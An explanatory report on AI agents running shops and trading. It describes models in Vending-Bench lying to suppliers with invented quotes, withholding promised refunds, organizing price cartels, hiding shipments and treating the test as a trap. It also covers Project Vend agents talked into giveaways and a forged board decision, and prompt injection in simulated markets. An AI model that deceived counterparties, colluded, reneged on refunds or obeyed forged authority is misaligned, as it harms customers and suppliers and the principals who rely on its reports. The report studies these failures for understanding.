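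Scores have risen quickly. Inc. reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,478 and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,017. The table lists later scores alongside the conduct Andon Labs reported, roughly in order of release. The September figures come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
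| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Withheld refunds, lied to suppliers, organized a price agreement |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Much the same |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted true prices to suppliers |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented supplier bids, made or proposed price agreements |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
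| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected price agreements |

These are averages of five or six runs, and results vary a lot between runs. The leaderboard gives Opus 5 a margin of ±$2,094, so its $245 lead over Opus 4.7 means little. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, four times the best score in the table.

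The bank balance leaves out at least one ordinary business cost, the fee for running the model. A simulated year costs $810 with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting those fees cuts Astra's lead from $1,087 to $381.

### Refunds, false quotes and price agreements

Opus 4.6 promised a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay it. In its review of the year, the model listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes and claimed to have saved hundreds of dollars, according to Claude World. It also falsely told a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from that company, and got a 40% price cut.

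Models often misremember figures, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in front of the model when it wrote, or if its reasoning shows it invented the number. Several cases meet that standard. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its previous distributor's prices. In another run, it told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00 for a soda when it was paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the invented price.

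Models can also compete in an "arena", where each runs a machine at the same location. Opus 4.6 recruited its competitors into a price agreement there, and bottled water went up to $3, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Opus 5 proposed or joined such agreements in all six of its arena games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, while still lying to suppliers. (Laboratory studies of price coordination use simpler markets.)

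A lie that gets a soda for $1.00 instead of $1.35 raises the balance, and so does refusing refunds. A real shop that refused refunds would lose some customers, but in the simulation refusing them probably doesn't reduce later sales. Andon Labs lists the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price as influences on sales, but not how the machine has treated its customers.

However, the highest scorer didn't lie. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports, citing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5.5 also beat Opus 4.7 with clean tactics in an arena match in April 2026. A firm doesn't have to choose between an honest agent and a profitable one, but it can't tell from earnings which agent is honest. GPT-6 Sol's balance came within 7% of GPT-6 Astra's, and the difference in their honesty shows only in their emails.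 *AutoVend* (2026), a vending test that covers several sites, similarly notes that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

Agents in real shops had the opposite fault in 2025. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), they regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit, and none made a meaningful profit. Yet the instructions in Anthropic's *Project Vend* also told the model to generate profits. The wording of an objective evidently doesn't determine how a model weighs it against everything else it has learned. In June 2026, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the machine in Anthropic's office was doing so well that he doubted humans could do much better, though he gave no financial accounts to support this.

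### Do the models know that nobody is real?

If a model thinks its suppliers are only other programs, its lies may be poor evidence of how it would treat real suppliers, just as bluffing at poker is poor evidence of dishonesty in business. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* raises the same reservation about the Opus 5 results.

At least one model did recognize the test. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), citing an Andon Labs post, that Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the benchmark's paper, including how the benchmark calculates sales. The model treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and a customer's complaint as a test question. It placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and came twelfth.

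The objection is a good reason not to treat the rate of lying in Vending-Bench as a forecast for real businesses. The true rate could be lower, because a model may lie more freely to suppliers it believes are fictional. It could also be higher, because a model that thinks a complaint is a test has a reason to answer it well.

This objection doesn't invalidate the evidence, though. According to NeuronFeed, an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then pursued it as "market stabilization", so it wasn't relying on the excuse that nobody was real. Models also behaved very differently in the same simulation, from Astra's honesty to Grok's written policy of hiding duplicate shipments, so the setting can't be the only cause. And if an agent can mistake a test for reality, it can presumably make the opposite error and treat a real supplier's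 bankruptcy as part of a test, so a firm can't count on its agent to know when it is dealing with real people.

Andon Labs could narrow the question by comparing runs in which a model voices suspicion with runs in which it doesn't. Invoices and emails from a real shop would be even better evidence.

### Ways to correct the objective

A firm can replace this week's profit with a longer-run measure, such as a customer's purchases over a year. In the shop example, that means estimating the $15. A shop that estimates $5 charges $57.50 and ends up with about $1,481, which is $25 below the best total. One that estimates $30 charges $50 and gives up only $6, so an owner who has to guess should guess high here. But the longer measure is still a proxy. Software that maximizes repeat purchases can offer discounts that lose money, and software that minimizes complaints can make it difficult to complain.

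An explicit constraint, such as a price cap, doesn't require an estimate of goodwill. A cap of $55 raises the shop's total from $1,450 to $1,500. Constraints are also the natural way to express rules that the principal won't break, but somebody has to foresee the situations they should cover. By the time of the Sydney siege, Uber had agreed with regulators to cap surge pricing in national emergencies throughout the United States, according to NDTV (2014), but the agreement didn't cover Australia. After a bomb exploded in New York in 2016, passengers again complained about surge fares. Fortune (2016) reported that Uber appeared to be issuing refunds, but it was unclear whether the passengers had misunderstood their fares or complained long after their rides.

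An agent can also follow the wording of a constraint without serving its purpose. In one run, Fable 5 refused in writing to join a price agreement while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. A rule against agreements wouldn't have changed what customers paid.

A firm with several objectives gives the software a weight for each. It might subtract $2 from profit for each refused refund. Software that maximizes the result would still refuse the $3.50 refund, because refusing scores $1.50 higher than paying. With a weight of $5 it would pay, but it would also pay anyone who made up a complaint about a $3.50 snack. In the 2025 shops, for example, pleasing customers counted for too much. It is often safer to set a minimum, such as paying every valid refund within a week, and have the software maximize profit while meeting it.

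Older pricing software couldn't follow written instructions, but a principal can tell a language model to pay the refunds it promises and never to invent a quote. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Mantas Mazeika of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety says that simple instructions such as "Do your own work" sometimes reduce cheating on tasks. Such instructions are a weak guarantee, and models that can describe price-fixing as market stabilization can also describe other forbidden conduct as acceptable. A proper test would rerun Vending-Bench with the same models and a prompt that forbids the reported conduct, then compare the balances and the emails.

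Choosing a model with a good record on cheating isn't enough either. Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate in the Center's test, CheatBench, at 11%, against 78% for Grok. In a separate test by the startup Gray Swan, Opus 5.5 exploited gaps in the scoring in 4.1% of cases, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. Yet it multiplied its real prices by 0.79 and emailed the results to a supplier. A firm that uses such an agent should compare the prices the agent quotes in its emails with the invoices it has received.

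## Manipulation of pricing and buying agents

Suppliers and customers can deceive an agent, just as an agent can deceive suppliers by inventing quotes. Manipulation means changing what a pricing or buying system observes or infers so that its decision favors the manipulator. Adverse selection needs no deception, because the other side only chooses which honest offers to accept. Accepting an iBuyer's generous offer for a damp house is adverse selection, but painting over the damp before filming the house for the iBuyer's app is manipulation.

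Better accuracy protects against selection, because the other side can profit only from errors the system already makes, whereas a manipulator creates new errors. If owners could use flattering footage to raise every estimate by $10,000, the iBuyer would lose as much as it would from a software fault that did the same.

A manipulator can target the market data that a system reads, the rules it follows or the conversations it holds. For example, if a marketplace trusts every new account, a seller with bad reviews can start again under another name. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) put language-model sellers in a simulated market where buyers relied on reputation. Nobody suggested cheating, but when the researchers probed the sellers' reasoning, they detected plans to reset an identity at a rate of 63.4%. The rate of actual cheating may differ. A marketplace could change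 the rule, perhaps by holding a deposit from new sellers.

### False signals in market data

An exchange lists unfilled orders to buy and sell in an order book, which many trading programs use to predict the next price. Spoofing means placing orders to mislead those programs and then cancelling them. If the book holds genuine orders for 1,000 shares on each side, buy orders make up half the total. A false order to buy 2,000 more raises that share to three-quarters, and a program that predicts higher prices when demand rises may pay more. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) explains a variant called layering, which spreads the false orders over several prices.

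The American futures regulator, the CFTC (2020), found that JPMorgan had placed hundreds of thousands of spoof orders in precious-metals and Treasury futures over at least eight years. JPMorgan paid a record $920 million to settle. In the simulated market in *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023), spoofing harmed the ten high-frequency traders that used the order book, and larger spoof orders did more harm, up to a limit. A program that ignores the order book avoids being misled by it but loses any true information it contains.

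Ride-hailing drivers have raised prices without placing false orders. WJLA's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges* describes 120 to 150 drivers waiting for evening passengers in a parking lot at the Washington airport. Several times a night, drivers turned off their apps together for a minute or two, and the software raised fares in response to the apparent shortage. In *Lyft says drivers tampering with surge pricing could be booted*, Youn and Theodorou (2019) quote a driver who put the surcharge at $10, $12 and sometimes $19. Uber replied that the behavior was against the rules and not widespread, and that technical safeguards helped prevent it.

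Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, analyzed the drivers' incentives as a game. Suppose two drivers compete for an average of 1.5 customers. The ordinary fare is $20, and the surcharge rises with the shortage of drivers, up to $20 when both are offline. Drivers who log off can return and take a customer before the fare falls. One driver's average earnings are then:

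| | Other driver stays online | Other driver logs off |
|---|---|---|
| Stay online | $15.00 | $26.67 |
| Log off | $13.33 | $30.00 |

Logging off alone costs a driver $1.67, while joining someone who has already logged off earns an extra $3.33. The tactic therefore depends on trust, which is easier to build among drivers who wait in the same parking lot.

The researchers also collected about 28 million Uber price estimates on 137 routes in 2019. At Reagan National, fares surged repeatedly in the evening with no apparent relation to the passenger capacity of arriving planes. The researchers found similar patterns in cities including Warsaw, Montreal and Chicago, and thought drivers probably caused those surges too, although this was unproven.

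A better forecast of passenger demand wouldn't stop this, because the drivers really are offline and the software treats a deliberate log-off as a shortage. If it averaged the number of available drivers over ten minutes, a two-minute log-off could lower the average by at most 20%, but fares would also respond more slowly to genuine shortages.

### Project Vend, phase one

Language-model agents are another target for manipulation, because anyone who can message them can try to influence their decisions. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, change prices and chat with customers on Slack, a workplace messaging app. It could also email Andon Labs, which restocked the shop and, without telling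 the agent, acted as its wholesaler.

The customers were Anthropic employees, who soon tried to get the agent to misbehave. It refused to order sensitive items but let them talk it into numerous discount codes. It also let customers use those codes to lower prices it had already quoted, and gave away goods from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where almost every customer worked for Anthropic, the agent agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

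The shop lost money overall, partly through mistakes that no one had persuaded the agent to make. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and the agent quoted prices without researching costs. It bought a large batch and priced the cubes below what it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. It raised a price in response to high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. It also kept charging $3 for Coke Zero, which employees could get free from a refrigerator next to the shop.

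### Phase two: newer models, procedures and a boss

Anthropic reported in December 2025 that the shop had improved considerably. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 replaced the original model. The new agent had software to track customers and orders, a browser to compare suppliers, and an inventory list that always showed what it had paid for each item. It could also collect payment before ordering. A person still checked purchases because the agent had no way to pay suppliers.

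Anthropic considered required procedures one of the most effective changes. Before answering a request for a new product, the agent had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools. Its quotes became higher and its delivery estimates longer, but both were more realistic. As phase two progressed, weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, even though the business had expanded to New York and London. A separate agent designed clothing and other branded goods, many of which made a decent profit.

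The results of adding a supervising agent, Seymour Cash, were less clear. The agent set sales targets, and financial decisions required its approval. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The supervisor also approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. Anthropic suggested that the shop may have become profitable despite the supervisor.

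A shop can give fewer discounts without saving money if it gives more expensive favors instead. Suppose it gives 100 discounts of $1 and ten refunds of $4 in a month, at a total cost of $140. If discounts fall to 20 and refunds triple to 30, the total is still $140. Anthropic published no dollar amounts for these categories, so the supervisor's net effect on margins is unknown.

The agents also remained easy to mislead. An employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. Claudius accepted the claim and, after more prompting, announced that a member of staff had become the actual chief executive. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until another employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans onion futures.

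### Three weeks in a newsroom

In November 2025, Anthropic let outsiders test the agent. The Wall Street Journal installed a vending machine in its newsroom, run at first by the phase-one model. The agent followed its rules strictly while only a few colleagues could write to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. One of them spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine, after which it announced a free-for-all meant to last a day. When another cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, it cut every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a live fish, wine and, for "marketing purposes", a PlayStation 5, then gave them away. By then the business had lost more than $1,000.

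The second version used Sonnet 4.5 and the supervising agent. For a while it rejected requests for lower prices. Then the journalist with the Soviet story produced a forged company document and minutes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended the supervisor's powers and all profit-making sales. Claudius passed this on to the supervisor, which eventually accepted it, and everything was free again.

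Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent had lost track of its goals as its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, filled up. Anthropic added that the model had fewer safeguards than its public products. The forgery also exploited the fact that neither agent could reliably check who was on the board.

### Microsoft's simulated marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested buying agents in a larger market than the newsroom trial, in which people tried to make a single seller fail. The market was built mainly at Microsoft, and agents acted for both customers and businesses. A customer's agent might be asked to order certain dishes from a restaurant with outdoor seating. It searched for restaurants, exchanged messages with their agents, received proposals and paid for one. An order that missed any requirement was worth nothing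 to the customer. The largest markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all fictional. A second version used contractors instead of restaurants.

Some businesses put false awards, invented reviews or warnings about competitors in their descriptions. Others used prompt injection, writing text that looked like an instruction to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attempts, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, though Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the strongest injections. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse, and injected instructions often redirected all their payments to the manipulator.

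Every model favored the first proposal it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 reached 100% in some conditions, so the model that was hardest to deceive was also among the most likely to take the first offer. A seller can exploit this habit by answering first, without having to lie. If three suppliers each set a price at random between $10 and $14, a buyer who takes the first offer pays $12 on average, while one who waits for all three and takes the lowest pays $11.

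These markets were static, and neither side learned from earlier sales. In a real market, sellers would presumably learn that faster offers win more sales, but developers could easily require an agent to wait for several offers.

### How newer models respond to pressure

Tests show that agents resist some manipulation tactics much better than others. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) had 17 models bargain for users while protecting the users' private information. Injected instructions raised the rate of breaches, such as revealing a passport number, by 16 percentage points. Probing questions about private facts raised it by four points and urgency raised it by one, while appeals to authority had no effect.

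How easily an agent is manipulated also depends on the model. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), one agent tried to talk another into its preferred meeting time. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma 4 gave way in 47% to 62% of the runs that used persuasion, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave way in under 1%. But 62% of Sonnet's runs ended with no meeting, largely because the other agent refused the compromise Sonnet had usually offered. A shop whose agent failed to reach a deal with difficult customers that often would still lose those sales, even if the customers were mostly at fault.

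In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured in money how much a sentence added to a product listing influenced a model's recommendations. They showed the model two closely matched products, added the sentence to one listing, then raised that product's price until the model recommended it only half the time. The table shows the price increase for headphones.

| Claim in the listing | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet |
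|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 customers | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Best-seller, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% |
| Top seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% |
| Recommended by experts | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| Only a few left | 1.6% | 0% |

On a $130 product, the 12.9% premium is worth about $17 to the seller. GPT-4o is an old model. A low premium can reflect a model's strong reaction to price rather than doubt about the claim. The researchers assumed the claims were true, in which case a popular product may deserve a premium. However, the model could not check the claims, and a false one would have looked the same.

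Fixed tests like these may understate the danger, because a real counterparty can change tactics after each refusal. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) built an attacker that did so. In one game, two players divided 100 points and each had costs of 30, so any agreement left 40 points of profit to share. Either player could walk away with zero. At first the attacker earned about 20 points. A program then repeatedly rewrote the attacker's instructions and kept the versions that earned most.

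The improved attacker averaged between 39 and 65 points against six models. Against GPT-5.2 it averaged 39.1 points, while GPT-5.2 lost an average of 13.1. The two sides' scores in any agreement add up to 40, so GPT-5.2 must have agreed to a deal in 13 of 20 games and lost an average of about 20 points per deal. It would have done better to refuse every deal. Most of the successful messages resembled ordinary negotiation, with deadlines and plausible but false statements about how the game worked.

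### Is helpfulness the weakness?

To explain the losses in Project Vend, Anthropic speculated after phase one that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests, but also said that many mistakes came from missing tools and inadequate instructions. After phase two, it still suspected that many of the problems came from training to be helpful.

The discount codes support that suspicion. The agent brought them back even though it already knew that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, so a lack of information can't explain the decision. The supervisor, which ran on the same underlying model, also approved most requests for leniency despite its talk of discipline.

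Eagerness to please doesn't explain some of Claudius's other mistakes. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. A shopkeeper too eager to please would have ordered it and earned $85 before delivery costs. Claudius sold the cubes at a loss partly because it hadn't looked up their cost. In phase two, the inventory list showed that information.

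Models with this kind of training are not always soft, either. Some withheld refunds and lied to suppliers in Vending-Bench. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), GPT-5.4 never paid above its limit when it faced an unyielding seller, but it closed only 6.64% of deals. A much smaller model trained to bargain closed 40.04%. GPT-5.4 lacked bargaining skill there, and a sterner character would have done little to fix that.

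An agent's disposition also depends partly on how it is set up. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) proposes that developers set a negotiating agent's warmth and dominance in small steps and hold them steady. Wang and colleagues had each of six models write a short list of lessons from its worst games, then added the list to that model's instructions. All six went from an average loss to an average profit against the same attacker. GPT-5.2 went from −13.1 points to +9.3 without any retraining.

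Missing tools and procedures therefore seem to explain most of the losses in ordinary trade, while the agent's helpfulness contributes more when customers apply pressure. A tougher agent wouldn't necessarily be safe. If it ignored every plea from customers but obeyed its board, it would still have followed the forged minutes unless it could check them through a channel the journalists didn't control.

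Project Vend's results can't separate the effects of the procedures and the instructions, because the model, tools and instructions all changed, and Anthropic's employees had begun to tire of asking for deals. A cleaner test would run the same model with and without the phase-two procedures, and with either friendly or firm instructions, against the same honest and hostile customers.

### What a patient adversary gains

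The journalist who sent 140 messages spent several hours getting some free snacks. The effort would be more worthwhile if the same trick worked in many shops. Suppose a trick costs $2,000 to develop and earns $15 per shop. Nobody would develop it to rob one shop, but it recovers its cost at the 134th, and 10,000 shops would yield $150,000. A $15 loss is too small for most shops to investigate and would fall below almost any spending cap.

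When many shops use the same model, an adversary can practice manipulating it in one shop and use the tactics that work in the others. This is harder with human clerks, because they differ from one another and tend to remember a customer who keeps returning with strange stories. If an agent starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, the adversary can keep trying without being recognized.

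It is uncertain how far a trick would spread, because shops give their agents different instructions and the same model can answer the same message differently. Wang and colleagues optimized each attacker against one fixed target, so their results don't measure how well an attack transfers to other shops.

Sharing a model can also help shops defend themselves. Once one shop discovers a trick, the model's provider can send a warning or an instruction to every shop using the model. In preliminary tests, agents with added rules mostly resisted newly optimized attackers, though a minority of cases needed further rounds of training. The provider may also be the only one able to spot a slow attack, because it could see the same odd request arrive at hundreds of shops that each receive it only once.

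## Runaway loops between automated traders and sellers

Automated pricing can also go badly wrong when nobody attempts deception. Two programs that each follow a sensible rule can drive a price to an absurd level just by reacting to each other.

### Loop gain

A feedback loop is a cycle in which one system's output becomes another's input and returns to the first. Suppose seller A always charges a times seller B's price, and B always charges b times A's. Once both have repriced, each price is a × b times what it was. This factor is the loop gain, g, and after n cycles:

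price = starting price × gⁿ

Each repricing cycle multiplies the price by a factor called the gain. The price grows exponentially if the gain is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. If two sellers each undercut the other by 0.17%, the gain is 0.9966, so their prices halve in about 204 cycles unless one of them reaches a price floor.

Many prices also have an anchor that pulls them back, such as a company's expected dividends. Each cycle then multiplies the price's distance from the anchor by the gain. With a gain of 0.5, a price that starts $10 above the anchor is $5 above it after one cycle and $2.50 above it after two, so it settles toward the anchor.

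Pricing software that acts on old data can make prices swing. Suppose it removes 80% of the error it sees each day. With fresh data, a $10 error falls to $2 and then to 40 cents. With day-old data, the software corrects for the previous day's error, even if the price has changed since. The price stays $10 too high for a second day, then is $2 too high, $6 too low and $7.60 too low before it turns back, and the swings gradually die out. If the software removed 120% of the error, the price would still settle within days with fresh data, but the swings would keep growing with day-old data.

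### A $23.7 million book about flies

In April 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on genetics. According to Eisen's account, quoted in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Heer, 2011), Amazon offered 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91.

Eisen tracked the prices of new copies from 8 to 18 April and worked out how the sellers set them. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), a seller called profnath charged 99.83% of the price set by its rival, bordeebook, and bordeebook charged about 127% of profnath's price. January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011) gives the second multiplier as 1.27059. Each cycle therefore multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.27059, or about 1.268. At that rate, a $100 book would reach the peak of $23,698,655.93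 in about 52 cycles.

The sellers probably completed one repricing cycle a day. When profnath charged $1.73 million, bordeebook's rule set its price at about $2.2 million. Ten more cycles would raise that to $23.7 million, which is consistent with the ten days Eisen watched. If the climb began near $100, it went on for more than seven weeks before either seller intervened. Programs that repriced every 15 minutes would have reached the same price in 13 hours.

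Each seller's pricing rule made sense on its own. According to the technology newsletter AskWoody, Eisen guessed that one seller had a copy and wanted to slightly undercut its competitor. The other, he thought, had no copy but a better reputation with customers, so it could charge more, buy the competitor's copy when an order came in, and keep the difference.

Neither seller would have found the loop by backtesting its own rule, because recorded prices don't react. With bordeebook's price recorded as $120, profnath's rule would have charged $119.80 and stopped there. The gain was also the product of both sellers' multipliers, and each seller knew only its own. Given bordeebook's markup, profnath would have had to undercut it by more than 21% to bring the gain below 1. A live experiment could have revealed the loop, since a seller that raised its price by 10% would have seen its rival do the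 same.

On 19 April profnath cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook's fell to $134.97, again 1.27059 times profnath's. A week later the only new copy on sale was bordeebook's, at $976.98, so somebody may have corrected the price but left the pricing rule in place.

The booksellers probably lost little, because a listing is only an offer that customers can ignore. In a stock market, however, programs react to each other by completing trades.

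### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell by about 9% in an episode that lasted 36 minutes, according to *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021). The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the American futures and securities regulators. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length.

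At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis (futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". Tying sales to volume is reasonable if heavy trading means there are many buyers, but volume also rises when the same contracts change hands repeatedly.

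High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the contracts. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that they bought for nine minutes and then sold aggressively for three. The extra volume made the fund's program sell faster. For another minute and a half, the high-frequency traders mostly traded contracts back and forth with each other.

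As a simplified example, suppose each contract the fund sells changes hands five times within a minute, including the fund's own sale. Those five trades cause the program to sell another 5 × 0.09, or 0.45, contracts in the next minute, so the loop has a gain of 0.45. The fund ends up selling about 65% faster than if nobody resold its contracts. If each contract changes hands twelve times, the gain is 1.08 and the fund's sales keep growing even if all other trading stays constant.

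The fund sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. If its program kept to 9% of trading volume, roughly 390,000 contracts changed hands in those 13 minutes. Yet Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders and other short-term intermediaries never held a combined net position of more than 6,000 contracts. The volume therefore greatly overstated how much these firms could absorb.

In another loop, a sudden fall in price made many trading programs stop automatically, which protected their owners but removed buyers and let the price fall further. At 2:45:28, unfilled buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level. The futures exchange's safeguard then paused trading for five seconds. Traders could enter new orders but not complete them, which gave buyers time to return and kept sales from setting off more sales. When trading resumed, the price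 stabilized and then began to recover.

Some individual shares and funds kept falling, partly because of stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price drops to a set level. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at least 60% above or below the 2:40 price. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

### The dispute over the cause

The market-data company Nanex rejects the official account. According to *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), Nanex blamed a flood of price quotes and delays in the New York Stock Exchange's quotation system, combined with bad news from Greece and sales of E-minis. It also found that the mutual fund's program only posted offers for buyers to accept, and made most of its sales after the price had reached its lowest point.

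By the regulators' figures, the fund had sold only 35,000 of its planned 75,000 contracts when trading paused, but that doesn't settle how those sales affected the price. Kirilenko and colleagues cite evidence against Nanex from Menkveld and Yueshen, who found that half of the fund's sell orders were market orders, which accept the best price available.

Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade over four days to study high-frequency traders. These firms' holdings had the same relation to price changes during the crash as on the three days before. Slides for *The Flash Crash* conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause it. But an unchanged trading rule can still do more damage, because how much it amplifies a price move depends on everyone else in the market. These firms tended to sell in the same seconds that prices fell, which matters more when other buyers have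 left.

Other researchers point to earlier or wider causes. Easley and colleagues found unusual order flow in the hours before the crash, while Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the normal link between the futures and a fund tracking the same index may have broken. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said in a statement, *Crash Cart*, that there was "no one culprit".

The evidence for loops is stronger than the evidence for any one trigger. *Mini-Flash Crashes, Model Risk, and Optimal Execution* (2017) cites a study which found that 95% of trading at the peak of the crash was a reaction to other trading. By that estimate, each trade with an outside cause led to an average of 19 more, a gain of 0.95 measured in trades rather than prices.

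### Language-model traders in simulated markets

A language model shown the Amazon listings might recognize that the prices were absurd, since used copies of the same book cost $35.54, which neither repricing rule took into account. It might equally follow other agents' prices. The difference already matters outside the laboratory, because AI agents trade on more than 150,000 Robinhood accounts, according to a figure from the brokerage cited in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026).

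Early tests were reassuring. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that older models formed fewer price bubbles than people did. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models and found much more variety. In each market, six agents forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods. The asset paid an average dividend of 3 per period and the interest rate was 5%, so its value was 3/0.05, or 60. The agents' forecasts determined the price:

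price now = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

If every agent expects the last price to continue, the gap between the price and 60 shrinks by about 5% a period, but it grows if they expect it to grow by more than 5%. The agents earned more for accurate price forecasts, whether or not the price was sensible, so an agent that recognized a bubble still had a reason to follow it.

GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash kept the price at or very near 60 when all six agents used the same model. Five other models formed bubbles, defined as a price above 300 for at least three periods, and four of them did so in every run. Human groups had formed bubbles in five of six markets. Qwen3-14B formed bubbles only with its reasoning switched on.

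Markets with six different models were unpredictable. Only two of the six models normally formed bubbles, but bubbles appeared in about half of 50 runs, sometimes after a long calm. Other markets combined five Qwen agents with one agent of a different model. Gemini 3 Flash first forecast 60, then began to predict what the others would forecast. It earned more than the Qwen agents, but bubbles formed and burst faster than in an all-Qwen market. GPT-5 Mini followed the trend more cautiously and slowed the bubbles down. Gemini recognized the original experiment from its training data, which may have helped it. Other mixtures of models might behave differently.

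Wang and Saxena simulated a crash instead of a bubble. They asked three models whether to buy, sell or hold after various price changes, then simulated agents that chose each action as often as the models had. Each agent held 300 shares worth $100 each and decided every four minutes. The table shows the deepest price fall, averaged across runs without false news.

| Agents in the market | After a large ordinary sale | After a 2010-sized shock |
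|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 using GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 using Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.6% | 10.8% |
| 400 using DeepSeek V4 Flash | 6.7% | 17.3% |

Luna never traded on a price change alone, so it added nothing to the loop. DeepSeek often sold after a large fall if it was already losing money. Gemini tended to buy after a fall if it had just acquired its shares, but sometimes sold once it was losing money, so the same model could damp a loop or amplify it. Faster decisions made the fall worse. When the DeepSeek agents decided every minute, the 2010-sized shock became a fall of 35.9%.

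A few hundred agents had such a large effect because the simulated stock was thinly traded. The models also saw only their own position and five minutes of prices, with no estimate of what the shares were worth.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) did give their agents such an estimate. Language models traded alongside programs that bought and sold at random. The more language models took part, the closer the price stayed to the asset's true value, even when that value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90.

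The agents' reliance on shared information became a weakness when the researchers added false commentary. In every round, each agent read eight comments claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. In markets where every trader was a language model, the average pricing error reached five to seven times its level with random traders alone. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders moved the price in the right direction, compared with 100% when the commentary was neutral. This was a severe test, since the comments were unanimous and told the agents to trade on the lower figure. (Agents can also make the same mistake because they share a model.)

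### Giving a seller's agent an anchor

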